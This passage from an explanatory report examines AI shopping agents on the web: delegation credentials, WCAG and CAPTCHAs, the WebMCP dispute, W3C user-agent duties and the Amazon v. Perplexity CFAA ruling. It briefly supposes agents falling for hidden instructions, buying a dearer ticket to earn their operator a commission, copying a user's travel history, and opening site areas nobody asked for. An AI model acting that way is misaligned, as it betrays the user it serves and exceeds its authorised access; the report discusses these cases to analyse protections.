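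South and colleagues suggest verifiable credentials, a W3C format, as a partial solution. The agent can limit what it reveals to the facts a site needs, and the site can check the signature without contacting a central provider. However, developers would have to rebuild much of the well-tested software that OpenID Connect already has for renewing and revoking tokens, so South and colleagues expect a mixture of the two to be most practical. They also suggest separate credentials for work and private life. None of these credentials needs to include the fact that the user is disabled or that the agent is assistive technology.

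Hashed User IDs protect privacy well between sites, because two sites can't match their codes for the same customer. Cloudflare still sees the username, which it needs to compute the code. Payment networks already see where people spend money, but a signed set of limits would also show them what the customer was looking for and how much they would have paid. Anonymous tokens reveal the least, though a site can still recognise a visitor who logs in or keeps the same IP address.

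### Stolen, shared and sold credentials

Cloudflare's *Securing non-human identities* compares an access token to a passport that anyone can use if it is stolen or leaked. A delegation credential can prevent this misuse by naming the agent's public key. The agent then has to sign each request with the matching private key, so a thief who copies only the credential can't use it.

This doesn't stop a user from renting out the whole agent. A scraping company could pay people to let their assistants copy prices, and every credential would be genuine. The risk is moderate for delegation tokens, because they identify the user, who could lose the account. It is higher for anonymous tokens, because no site can tell who sold them. If each person gets 20 tokens a day and each token loads one page, a scraper that buys from 1,000 people can load 20,000 pages a day. Short expiry times and small allowances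 raise the price of tokens but don't prevent their sale. Payment credentials are the least attractive to sell, because the buyer could spend the seller's money.

Some account sharing is legitimate. For example, a man with limited use of his hands may want his daughter to instruct his agent. A Hashed User ID can't distinguish between them because both use his account. A delegation token could name her as someone he has allowed to act for him, which would be safer than sharing a password.

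### Agents that people run themselves

South and colleagues intend their scheme to work whether an AI company or the user runs the agent. The agent's owner controls its keys, which suits an open-source agent on a home computer. But it is hard to persuade a site to believe what the agent's token contains, because a user can register a scraper and describe it as a shopping assistant. 1Password, which sells a password manager, points out that an agent running locally can't vouch for itself. It proposes that a separate, trusted app on the same computer hold the keys and check each action as it happens. That protects the user's keys from a misled agent but gives the app's maker new power.

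The choice of OpenID provider raises the same problem. People can run their own, but a railway has little reason to trust one it has never heard of. If sites accept only a few large providers, a person who runs an agent to avoid depending on big technology companies will still need an account with one of them.

The payment schemes are probably the hardest for self-hosted agents to join, since Visa and Mastercard vet or register the agents they support. Google's scheme is more promising because the user's signature provides much of the proof, although the bank and the shop still have to accept it. Hashed User IDs require nothing of the agent, because Cloudflare computes them from the login.

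Anonymous tokens may suit the blind shopper's assistant best. The browser holds these tokens, so an agent working in it could use them without registering anywhere. But this advantage would disappear if issuers gave tokens only to approved browsers or recent phones.

### What the agent does once a site lets it in

Suppose the railway sells two tickets to Brussels, at 31 and 59 euros, on trains that leave ten minutes apart. The agent buys the more expensive one because the agent's operator earns a commission on it, so the shopper pays 28 euros too much. The railway's checks still all succeed, because the credential is genuine, the shopper signed it, the quantity is one and the price is under 60 euros.

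No credential can rule this out, because it contains only the limits the user thought to set. The shopper could add "the cheapest ticket", but the agent might choose a train with three changes and no assistance at the stations. The railway also cannot see what happens to the data it sends. An agent that opens the shopper's account to buy a ticket could also copy the record of past journeys and pass it to the agent's operator.

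id4all, in *Trust Me, I'm Your Agent*, compares this with hiring a financial adviser, whose interests may also differ from the client's. Clients don't rely on the adviser's identity card. They have contract law, professional licences and a legal duty on the adviser to act in their interest, while AI agents so far have only "promising but incomplete protocols".

Technical limits still reduce the damage. If the railway enforces the credential, an agent that falls for hidden instructions can waste at most the price of one ticket, whereas an agent with the shopper's password could empty the account. South and colleagues also suggest that the delegation token include an address where sites can log what the agent did. The shopper could learn from the log that a 31-euro ticket was available, but only after the agent had bought the other one.

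## Accessibility standards, bot checks and agents

Once a site admits an AI agent, the agent still needs pages it can operate, as a screen reader does. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops standards for web pages, has published the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) since 1999, and many accessibility laws refer to them. WCAG helps users' agents indirectly, because well-labelled pages are easier for any software to use. But it doesn't require sites to admit agents, and it expressly allows tests that keep software out.

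### What WCAG requires

W3C's *Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.2*, the current version, sets out four principles for web content, which should be perceivable, operable, understandable and robust. The principles divide into 13 guidelines, and those into 86 success criteria, which auditors check. The criteria are testable statements that don't depend on a particular technology, and each has a level from A (the most basic) to AAA. To conform at level AA, the usual target, a page must meet all 55 criteria at A and AA. If a purchase takes several pages, every page has to conform, so one inaccessible bot check at the checkout makes the whole process fail.

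Four criteria matter most for bot checks and agents:

| Criterion | Level | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1.1 Non-text Content | A | Pictures and sounds need text alternatives. A CAPTCHA needs only text that explains its purpose, plus another version that uses a different sense |
| 3.3.8 Accessible Authentication (Minimum) | AA | No step of a login may depend on a memory test or puzzle, unless the site offers another method, lets software help, or asks people to recognise objects or pictures they supplied |
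| 3.3.9 Accessible Authentication (Enhanced) | AAA | The same, without the exceptions for objects and users' own pictures |
| 4.1.2 Name, Role, Value | A | Software can read each control's name, type and current state |

WCAG makes an exception for CAPTCHAs in 1.1.1 because a text description of the puzzle would give bots the answer. New Zealand Government guidance lists the standard way to comply, adding a second CAPTCHA that uses a different sense, but advises sites to avoid CAPTCHAs where possible. A shop that offers a picture puzzle and an audio recording can therefore meet 1.1.1, even though many blind people fail audio CAPTCHAs and deaf-blind people can use neither version.

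The login rule in 3.3.8 also has gaps. It doesn't cover a puzzle that appears before a guest checkout or a news article, and it exempts object recognition tests, such as picking out the photos with traffic lights. The accessibility website e-include.eu advises against making image puzzles the only route. This is good advice, but it is stricter than the criterion.

WCAG comes closest to protecting a program that acts for its user in the part of 3.3.8 that lets software help with a login. A login that requires a remembered password can pass if people can paste the password or let a password manager fill it in. An agent that enters a saved password does much the same job, but a site can support password managers and still refuse the agent.

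Criterion 4.1.2 is the one that most affects whether an agent can operate a page. Here are two ways to build the same button:

```
<div onclick="add()"><img src="cart.png"></div>

<button onclick="add()">Add oat milk to basket</button>
```

Both versions work with a mouse. The browser uses the page's code to build an accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's contents that gives each control's name, role and state. The second version appears in the tree as a button named "Add oat milk to basket", while the first doesn't appear as a button. Screen readers depend on this tree, and *AI Agents, Accessibility, and an Uncertain Future for the Web* (Flanagan, 2026) explains that AI agents increasingly use it too. An agent that works from screenshots might guess what the cart picture means, but a screen reader user may never find it.

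WCAG 3, the planned successor, won't change any of this soon. The working draft that W3C (2026) published in September still needs several years of work, and W3C's *WCAG 3 Introduction* says WCAG 2 will remain in use for several years after that. The draft requires an equivalent text alternative for all non-text content that isn't decorative, with no exception for CAPTCHAs. Read literally, this would ban picture puzzles, but the drafters say they haven't yet added "essential exceptions". The draft's scope may matter more for agents, because it also covers user agents, meaning browsers and assistive technologies. W3C could therefore eventually set accessibility requirements for AI agents themselves. For example, it could require an audible sign that the agent is still working, which Comet didn't give in the Milan study.

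### W3C's objections to CAPTCHAs

W3C's *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a draft update of a 2019 note, concludes that any test that asks people to perform a task will exclude many disabled people. It reviews the main methods:

| Method | Whom it excludes or burdens | Other weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Blind, low-vision and dyslexic people, and people who don't read the script | Software reads the text increasingly well, so sites distort it further |
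| Distorted speech | Deaf and hard-of-hearing people, and many with cognitive disabilities | Researchers beat Google's audio test 90% of the time with Google's own speech recognition |
| Logic and word puzzles | People with language, learning or cognitive disabilities | A site needs a huge stock of questions |
| Picture comparison | Blind and low-vision people | Software can solve many of the puzzles |
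| Invisible checks | Nobody, if they work properly | Some collect a lot of data about each visitor |
| Tokens from an earlier check | Few people, because they require little interaction | The site relies on another company |

W3C also suggests alternatives such as two-step verification, in which the user confirms a login on a second device. It describes a promising experimental test in which people identify a familiar object from either a picture or a sound. Screen reader users found the test easy, but researchers had not established how well it kept bots out.

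The note now seems too favourable to invisible checks. They pose no barrier only if they classify people correctly, which behavioural checks may not always do. They can also be worse than puzzles for delegated agents. When a puzzle appears, the blind shopper can at least try to take over from the assistant, but a hidden score gives the shopper nothing to solve. W3C assumed in 2021 that sites need to know whether a visitor is a human or a software robot, but the shopper's assistant is software acting for a human.

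### Whether WCAG's definitions cover agents

WCAG defines a user agent as software that "retrieves and presents web content for users". W3C's *Guidance on Applying WCAG 2 to Non-Web Information and Communications Technologies (WCAG2ICT)* gives browsers, media players and assistive technology as examples. An assistant that reads out a recipe clearly fits this definition. One that buys a ticket and reports only "done" fits less well, because it presents almost nothing. New kinds of software can still count as user agents, since the guideline above 4.1.2 calls for compatibility with "current and future user agents", as summarised in arc42's *WCAG 2.2*.

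Under WCAG, assistive technology acts as a user agent, or works alongside one, to meet needs of disabled users that mainstream software doesn't. An agent built for people with tremors qualifies, but a general-purpose agent such as Comet is harder to classify because most of its features are for everyone. According to WCAG's notes, the line between mainstream and assistive software is not absolute. It makes most sense to treat a general-purpose agent as a user agent that some people use as assistive technology.

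In WCAG, both labels describe software that a page's content has to work with, but they don't give that software a right to receive the page.

### Unreadable pages and deliberate refusals

Suppose one railway's website has a calendar whose buttons have no names. The blind passenger's agent can't choose a date, and neither can a passenger with a screen reader. The website fails WCAG success criterion 4.1.2, and fixing the calendar would help both passengers.

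A second railway labels everything correctly, but its server detects the agent and returns a page that reads "Automated access is not allowed". WCAG covers the first railway's labelling faults, and it also requires the text of this page to be readable. But no criterion requires the second railway to send the timetable instead.

If the second railway shows a CAPTCHA instead, WCAG requires an alternative that uses a different sense, which the passenger might be able to solve, but it doesn't require one that the agent can solve. Criterion 1.1.1 describes the purpose of such a test as confirming that the visitor is "a person rather than a computer", so WCAG treats excluding computers as a legitimate aim.

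A filter that mistakes a screen reader user for a bot and blocks them is a harder case. Content has to work with users' assistive technology to conform, so an auditor could reasonably count the block as a failure. But the auditor might never see it, because the filter reacts to a particular visitor's behaviour and IP address, while an audit usually examines the pages.

### The dispute over WebMCP

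Some browser developers want sites to describe their functions to agents directly. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, which lets a page register "tools", functions with a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs they need. A shop could register a tool named `addToCart` that takes a product and a quantity, and an agent could call it without looking for the button. Developers can write a tool in JavaScript (the imperative version) or annotate an existing HTML form (the declarative version). Google promises that agents will complete tasks more accurately with these tools (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

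The team behind Safari, Apple's browser, formally opposed the proposal in June 2026. *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users* (Grigsby, 2026) quotes the comment by the team's Mike Wyrzykowski, who calls an agent acting for a user "in effect, assistive technology". Wyrzykowski argues that an agent should operate a site as its user would and that the site shouldn't single it out. If an agent struggles with a page, he argues, the site should improve the page's HTML or its ARIA labels, which are extra names and roles written for assistive technology, because this also helps people. In another passage, quoted in hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*, he points out that agents would still choose tools by their descriptions, and that the WebMCP specification offers "no guarantee" that a tool does what its description claims.

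Google first replied by asking whether Safari's team would accept the declarative version alone, and what changes would make the imperative version acceptable, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). In August, Google's Dominic Farolino gave a fuller defence to the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), the W3C body that reviews new web features. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the group's public record, records his argument that AI companies have found it slow, costly and unreliable to have agents operate pages built for people. He cited developers' tests in which WebMCP was four to five times faster and three to eight times cheaper. He also noted that Apple's own assistant, Siri, controls Mac apps through a similar layer of declared actions, even though those apps are known for being accessible.

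The comparison with Siri is a fair challenge to Apple. The speed tests are good evidence that tools help agents, but they don't show that tools help people who browse without an agent. Farolino's early usage figures, about 172 million registrations of imperative tools and 20,000 of declarative ones, mainly show what developers find convenient. Shopify was already deploying WebMCP across many shops, so a few large platforms could account for much of the total.

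*WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* takes a position between the two. A tool can express a whole task, such as booking a flight from Berlin to Amsterdam for one adult and two infants, while an accessibility tree can only list a page's controls. But the specification's own `addToCart` example contacts the shop's server without touching the page. If the visible button doesn't work with a screen reader, it stays broken, and the shop is less likely to notice because agents' orders still go through. The article proposes tying every tool to a real control that people can use, though it concedes that such a rule could check whether the control exists but not whether it works well.

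This compromise is better than choosing between tools and good HTML. Screen readers could also offer the tools to users as commands. The WebMCP draft from the Web Machine Learning group lists assistive technologies among the software that can call tools, although Wyrzykowski quotes the proposal as "not designed for ingestion by accessibility technology". The drafters seem to have left accessibility until late. Di Maio reported on a W3C mailing list that the accessibility section of the February 2026 draft was empty.

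The TAG has not yet decided on WebMCP. In interim comments on 26 October, it warned that the proposal could create descriptions that only agents can reach, and even a "web for agents" that people can't operate by the usual means. Some members want the declarative version finished first, while others like the proposal as it stands. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supports a separate layer for agents and is negotiating changes to it.

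WebMCP wouldn't stop sites from blocking agents either. A site that registers tools has invited agents to use them, but it also chooses which tools to offer. A shop could offer a tool for buying a subscription but none for cancelling it, and block agents that try to use the ordinary cancellation page.

### What an agent owes its user

*W3C and the State of the Web in the AI Era* (Le Hegaret, 2026), a W3C discussion paper of 20 October, describes agents more generously than WCAG does, with browsers and AI agents both "acting as web user agents". Le Hegaret says agents are likely to keep using ordinary websites because browsers already handle logins and security and let a person step in. Cornelißen (2026), in *W3C will Regeln für KI-Agenten im Web*, stresses that the paper is neither a standard nor an official recommendation.

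Two days later the TAG published W3C's *User Agents* (2026), a note which W3C then presented to a wider audience in November. The note defines a user agent as software that interacts with outside websites on behalf of its user, and it names generative AI systems that perform actions for people. It gives every user agent three duties:

- **Protection** means keeping the user safe and revealing no more data to sites than the user wants. An agent that copied a passenger's travel history to its operator without permission would breach it.
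- **Honesty** includes making clear what the agent did and what resulted. Comet fell short in the Milan study when it chose a product option without mentioning that there was a choice.
- **Loyalty** means putting the user's interests ahead of everyone else's, including those of the company that made the software. An agent that buys a dearer train ticket to earn its operator a commission is disloyal.

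These duties address problems that signatures and delegation credentials can't solve. But the note provides no way to enforce them, and neither W3C nor its members have endorsed it. Its definition of a user agent is also broad enough that a firm copying prices for a client might claim to run one.

The note allows a user agent to make a "credible commitment" to a site, which means accepting a limit on the user's options in return for a service. It doesn't require a loyal agent to get around a block whenever its user would benefit. An agent could therefore promise to load no more than one page a second and keep that promise without being disloyal. Such a commitment is more useful to sites than the label "user agent" because they can check whether the agent keeps to the limit.

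### Hiding a disability while identifying an agent

W3C's *Web Platform Design Principles* (2026) tells designers of web features not to let sites detect assistive technology, because a site that knows a visitor uses a screen reader could deny or restrict service. The use of assistive technology is also sensitive information that could reach people who wish the user harm, including governments. W3C applies the principle even to well-meant features. An earlier proposal, the Accessibility Object Model, included signals to the page that only assistive technology would trigger, and its designers replaced them with signals that look like ordinary input.

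Some sites want agents to identify themselves. Rijo describes a November position paper in which Cloudflare asks for proof of whom an agent serves. But if a blind shopper's agent is assistive technology, identifying the agent may reveal that the shopper uses such technology.

How much an agent's signature reveals about a user's disability depends on who else uses the agent. If a general assistant has a million users, of whom 150,000 are disabled, the railway can infer from the operator's signature a 15% chance that this passenger is disabled, which may be no more than it would guess about any passenger. If instead the passenger uses a specialist agent, and 490 of its 500 users have tremors, the railway can infer with 98% confidence that the passenger has a tremor, even though nobody has disclosed it.

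Lists of approved assistive agents have a serious drawback, even when a disability organisation keeps them. A shop that admits an agent because it is on such a list learns something about the customer's health. Including specialist agents in a general list of well-behaved agents would help only if the signature didn't name the specialist operator. Anonymous tokens are safer, as long as the issuer gives the same tokens to everyone.

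The principle doesn't formally forbid signatures, because it advises designers of web platform features and Web Bot Auth is an IETF project. But the reasons behind the principle still apply. Even a bank has no need to know why a customer uses an agent, though it has good grounds to ask whether one is moving the customer's money.

### Agents as a substitute for accessible design

Agents could give site owners an excuse to neglect accessibility. If an agent can work out what an unlabelled button does, a shop may decide that labelling it is a waste of money. Some TAG members fear that WebMCP would encourage this by removing a commercial reason to build accessible pages. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* compares WebMCP with the separate "accessible versions" that sites once offered and then failed to maintain.

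Even so, assistants do help some disabled people. The same article reports that Léonie Watson, who chairs W3C's board and uses a screen reader, has described an assistant that let her search for clothes, ask about them and fill a basket by voice. It was almost the only way she had been able to shop for clothes independently.

Agents might also improve ordinary pages. Many agents read the accessibility tree, so a shop that wants their orders has a new reason to label its buttons. Flanagan thinks the effect could be good, bad or negligible, and nobody has measured it yet. In an early sign of misuse, one TAG member reported that developers were stuffing ARIA labels with text for agents, which a screen reader may read aloud to a person. According to Cornelißen, Le Hegaret's paper recommends leaving ARIA alone. That is compatible with Safari's position as long as sites use ARIA to describe controls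 accurately and don't fill it with instructions for AI models.

WCAG gives site owners little support for relying on agents to make up for inaccessible pages. Success criterion 4.1.2 requires a control's name to come from information the site's author supplied, so an unlabelled button doesn't conform even if an agent guesses its name correctly. A site can offer an alternative to a page that fails, but the alternative must itself be a conforming page that does everything the original does, so a tool that only an agent can call doesn't qualify.

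Accessible web pages matter most for people who can't use AI or who avoid it, for example to protect their privacy. People who rely on agents are at risk too, because a shop can block agents at any time. If a shop leaves its buttons unlabelled because agents can cope, and its bot filter later starts blocking those agents, a blind shopper can't buy anything there with either an agent or a screen reader.

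## Computer access law and Amazon v. Perplexity

WCAG leaves a shop free to refuse an agent, but it doesn't help the shop if the agent comes back. In the United States, companies that go to court to keep software out have often relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against unauthorised access to computers. In August 2026 a federal appeals court ruled for the first time on how the CFAA applies to an AI agent, in Amazon's suit against Perplexity over the assistant in its Comet browser. Perplexity won the appeal, largely because Comet runs on the user's own computer, but Amazon still has other ways to shut Comet out.

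### What the CFAA forbids

Congress wrote the CFAA to stop computer break-ins. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity, traces the law to fears of hacking in the early 1980s. A 1984 congressional report cited *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war, as a realistic picture of what home computers could do.

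The CFAA is a criminal law, but companies can also sue under it. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary of the Amazon case, lists what they must prove. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, or exceeded its authorisation, and so obtained information from a protected computer. The loss must be at least $5,000 within a year. "Protected" covers practically any computer on the internet, so most disputes are about access and authorisation.

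In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), Power Ventures ran a website that let people see their social networks in one place. With its users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and caused promotional messages to go out. It continued after Facebook told it to stop, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held it liable. The court compared Facebook to a bank, which can turn away someone carrying a shotgun even if a customer has lent that person the key to a safe deposit box.

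Van Buren v. United States (2021) concerned a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded authorised access. The law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are closed to them, and the database was open to him, whatever his reasons for using it.

In hiQ v. LinkedIn (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that hiQ probably hadn't accessed LinkedIn "without authorization" when it scraped profiles that anyone could read without logging in. But LinkedIn eventually won the case. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the trial court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

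Meta v. BrandTotal (2022) was about a browser extension that collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. A federal trial court in California declined to apply the CFAA because the extension didn't communicate with Meta's servers.

Amazon's dispute with Perplexity resembles Power Ventures in that the users had agreed to the access but the site had refused it. It also resembles BrandTotal in that the software ran in the user's own browser.

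### How Comet shops on Amazon

Comet works like any other browser until the user turns on its optional AI agent, the Assistant. Suppose the blind shopper opens Amazon in Comet and asks for oat milk:

1. The browser requests a search page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the shopper's instructions.
3. Perplexity's AI works out the next step, such as opening the second result, and sends it back.
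4. The Assistant carries out that step in the browser, which sends Amazon the next request.

Perplexity's servers communicate with the shopper's computer and never with Amazon's. According to EFF, the shopper's Amazon password also stays on the shopper's computer, as it would with Chrome or Firefox.

Amazon had objected to Perplexity's agents well before it sued. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in late 2024 Amazon asked Perplexity to stop using them, and that Perplexity agreed but started again when it released Comet. Before the release, Amazon had warned Perplexity that it wouldn't authorise the company's AI products. Ropes & Gray adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, complaining that the Assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and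 didn't identify itself.

Amazon also said that the Assistant degraded the shopping experience. SiliconANGLE suggested that Amazon was also protecting tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue. An advertising motive wouldn't weaken Amazon's complaint about disclosure, but it would be a reason to be sceptical of its claim about the shopping experience.

### The injunction of March 2026

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that a court can make before trial if the plaintiff will probably win. She found that Perplexity had probably broken the law by entering password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation, even if every customer had given permission.

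The order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's systems and from creating or taking over accounts for that purpose. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it also required Perplexity to destroy the data it had obtained in this way. But Chesney suspended the order for a week to let Perplexity appeal, and Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the injunction never took effect.

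In its brief to the appeals court, Amazon called Comet "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The judges seemed less sure at the hearing in June. One worried about "unintended consequences" of upholding the order (Riley, 2026, *9th Circ. Fears Unknowns In Amazon's Fight With Perplexity AI*). Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," he said, according to a news report carried by Stockopedia.

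### The decision of 4 August

A three-judge Ninth Circuit panel vacated the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion holds that the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not.

The opinion starts from the text of the CFAA, which punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel took "whoever" to mean a person. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the panel's conclusion that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". But the panel still had to decide whether Perplexity or the user was accessing Amazon through the Assistant, because its definition of "whoever" includes corporations.

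The panel found that the user was the one accessing Amazon's system because of the path the requests take. Following Van Buren, it read "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one. Only the shopper's browser enters Amazon's system. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends back instructions, which the panel held is not by itself entry, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. In Power Ventures, by contrast, the company's own systems caused messages to appear on Facebook without going through a user's machine.

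This is a sensible reading of "access", but it makes liability depend on whether the clicks go through the shopper's laptop or straight from Perplexity's servers to Amazon, which hardly matters to Amazon. Perplexity's servers choose the clicks either way, so Amazon would get much the same requests and suffer the same harm, if any.

Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at a checkout. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The panel didn't need to decide how to classify the Assistant, and Rijo points out that it left the argument open.

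Amazon lost on the California law for the same reason, but this part of the decision is less convincing because the state law defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes unauthorised access. Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the shopper's browser to open a page, even though the browser makes the request.

The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule matters in a civil suit because the CFAA defines civil and criminal violations in the same words. The panel reasoned that if Amazon's refusal were enough to make the Assistant's visits unauthorised, people could face criminal charges for shopping with an AI browser.

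Finally, the panel weighed the harm of keeping the injunction against the harm of lifting it. Amazon argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the panel found this weak and abstract as evidence of lasting harm. Amazon's cybersecurity concerns didn't persuade the judges either. The panel wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The price argument is also weak because if the Assistant picks an expensive carton of oat milk, the shopper loses money but Amazon probably doesn't.

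### Whether Amazon's refusal should count

Amazon's best argument is that shopping agents are like food delivery apps, which have to respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. A customer can't consent on the restaurant's behalf. This argument doesn't depend on seeing Perplexity as a hacker. Amazon made the comparison when it blocked Meta's assistant Muse in September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports the comparison along with Amazon's more specific complaints about Muse, including that it doesn't identify itself and seems to store customers' credentials. Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords.

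But a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to the app's own customers, while a Comet user is still Amazon's customer and orders through an Amazon account. The shopper is more like someone who sends an assistant to the supermarket with a list. Amazon has a stronger case on disclosure. Perplexity knew that Amazon wanted to recognise the Assistant and chose to make that difficult. A shop can reasonably want to know that software is placing an order, even if it has no good reason to refuse the order.

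The civil liberties groups were more worried about the law than about either company. EFF argues that Amazon's reading would let site owners decide which tools people may use to read the web, and that they could use this power against competitors. ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, argues that the same reading would threaten journalists and researchers, who use scrapers and browser extensions to investigate problems such as discrimination in housing and job advertising, often against a platform's wishes. Most of these tools only automate what a person could do by hand, given enough time.

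These are strong reasons not to let a website's owner decide what counts as a federal crime. They are less relevant to how agents should behave in a customer's account. EFF points out that anyone can read most of Amazon's pages without logging in, but Amazon sued over what the Assistant did in accounts that require a password. A narrow CFAA also protects commercial scrapers as much as it protects researchers, so sites will need some other law to deal with the scrapers.

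### Amazon's next moves

On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026). Amazon called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September. Amazon has 90 days from that date, until 9 December 2026, to petition the Supreme Court, unless it gets an extension. It doesn't appear to have filed by 5 December.

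The case has gone back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit about what Perplexity's servers do. Constantin describes the new complaint as relying on contract law, not hacking law, but the accusation could still matter to the CFAA claims. The panel was only predicting who would win on the evidence it had, and its prediction depended on how the servers behaved. If the trial court finds that they contacted Amazon directly, the prediction would no longer have that basis.

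### Cloud agents and on-demand fetchers

The panel limited its ruling to the Assistant and to the evidence in the case. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," it wrote. The law firm Shumaker concludes that a court will look at how a system is built and won't stop at the label "agentic AI". No court has yet said how the ruling applies to other designs, but the earlier cases suggest some answers:

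| Design | Whose computer contacts the site | Pages behind a login | Public pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant in the user's browser | The user's | The operator is probably not liable under the CFAA | The same |
| Agent in the operator's cloud | The operator's | Uncertain, and Power Ventures helps a site that has told the operator to stop | hiQ helps the operator |
| On-demand fetcher | The operator's | Seldom relevant, since most fetchers don't log in | hiQ helps the operator |

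An operator that runs its agent in the cloud can't use Perplexity's main defence, because the operator's own servers send the requests. If Amazon tells the operator to stop and the operator's agent then logs in to a customer's account, the facts would look a lot like those in Power Ventures. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) therefore advises companies to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their agents use.

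A cloud operator could reply that the user still gives the orders. In comments on McCarthy's post, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, brings up the Cablevision case, in which the court held that customers made the copies when they pressed a button to record television programmes on the company's equipment. By the same logic, the blind shopper accesses Amazon even when the browser runs in a data centre. The argument is fair, but Cablevision was a copyright case, and the Ninth Circuit relied heavily on the user's machine.

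An on-demand fetcher also contacts sites from its operator's servers, so the operator probably accesses them. But a fetcher mostly reads pages that are open to everyone, and under hiQ a visitor to such pages probably doesn't need authorisation. Amazon disallowed ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt file in 2025, but it didn't put its product pages behind a login. OpenAI would have a much weaker case if ChatGPT-User got past a paywall.

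Under these distinctions, the operator of a cloud agent that signs its requests runs more legal risk than the maker of an assistant in the user's browser. An operator that cares mainly about avoiding lawsuits will therefore move its agent onto users' devices. This is unfortunate because sites have the most trouble recognising agents there, though it does let users keep their passwords on their own computers.

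The answer could also change when an agent acts autonomously. Cooley notes that a company with greater control over its agent might count as accessing a site itself. Suppose a shopper asks for oat milk and the agent, without being asked, opens a part of the site that is closed to customers. The shopper didn't intend that and the agent isn't a person, so nobody has "intentionally" accessed that part of the site unless a court attributes the act to the agent's operator. The August decision doesn't explain when a court should do so.

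### What sites can still do

Sites can still block agents by technical means. The decision removes one way to sue Perplexity but doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet. Amazon blocked Meta's Muse six weeks later, and TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, argues that Amazon turned to its Conditions of Use because Muse had no name to list in robots.txt and the CFAA was no longer available. The CFAA claim is too strong, since the panel ruled on Comet's design and another agent's could differ.

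A site can also enforce its terms of service. In a footnote, the panel said its decision leaves Amazon free to regulate access through the terms its users accept. LinkedIn's judgment against hiQ shows that a contract claim can succeed where a CFAA claim fails. But the contract has to bind the defendant. Amazon's customers agreed to its conditions when they opened their accounts, but the maker of an agent may never have agreed to anything. Terms are also harder to enforce against people who read a page without logging in, because those readers may not have seen the terms.

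Trespass to chattels is an older remedy, for interference with movable property, and US courts have applied it to servers. In eBay v. Bidder's Edge (2000), an auction comparison site's crawler sent eBay about 100,000 requests a day. That was less than 2% of eBay's traffic, but a federal court in California ordered the crawler off eBay, partly because other companies might otherwise send crawlers too and together slow the site down.

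The California Supreme Court required a stronger showing of harm in Intel v. Hamidi (2003). A former Intel employee had sent six rounds of critical emails to as many as 35,000 of the company's staff. Intel lost because the emails neither damaged its computers nor impaired their functioning, and the court didn't count the time staff spent reading them as harm to the computers.

After Hamidi, a site would struggle to win a trespass claim over one person's agent. An agent that opens 40 pages a day puts no measurable strain on Amazon. It would take 2,500 such agents to match the Bidder's Edge crawler's 100,000 daily requests, and a shop of Amazon's size would hardly notice even that load now. A small museum might notice that many requests, and if they came from one operator's cloud, the museum would have a plausible claim against that operator. Lost advertising probably wouldn't support a trespass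 claim, since skipping an advert doesn't impair a server.

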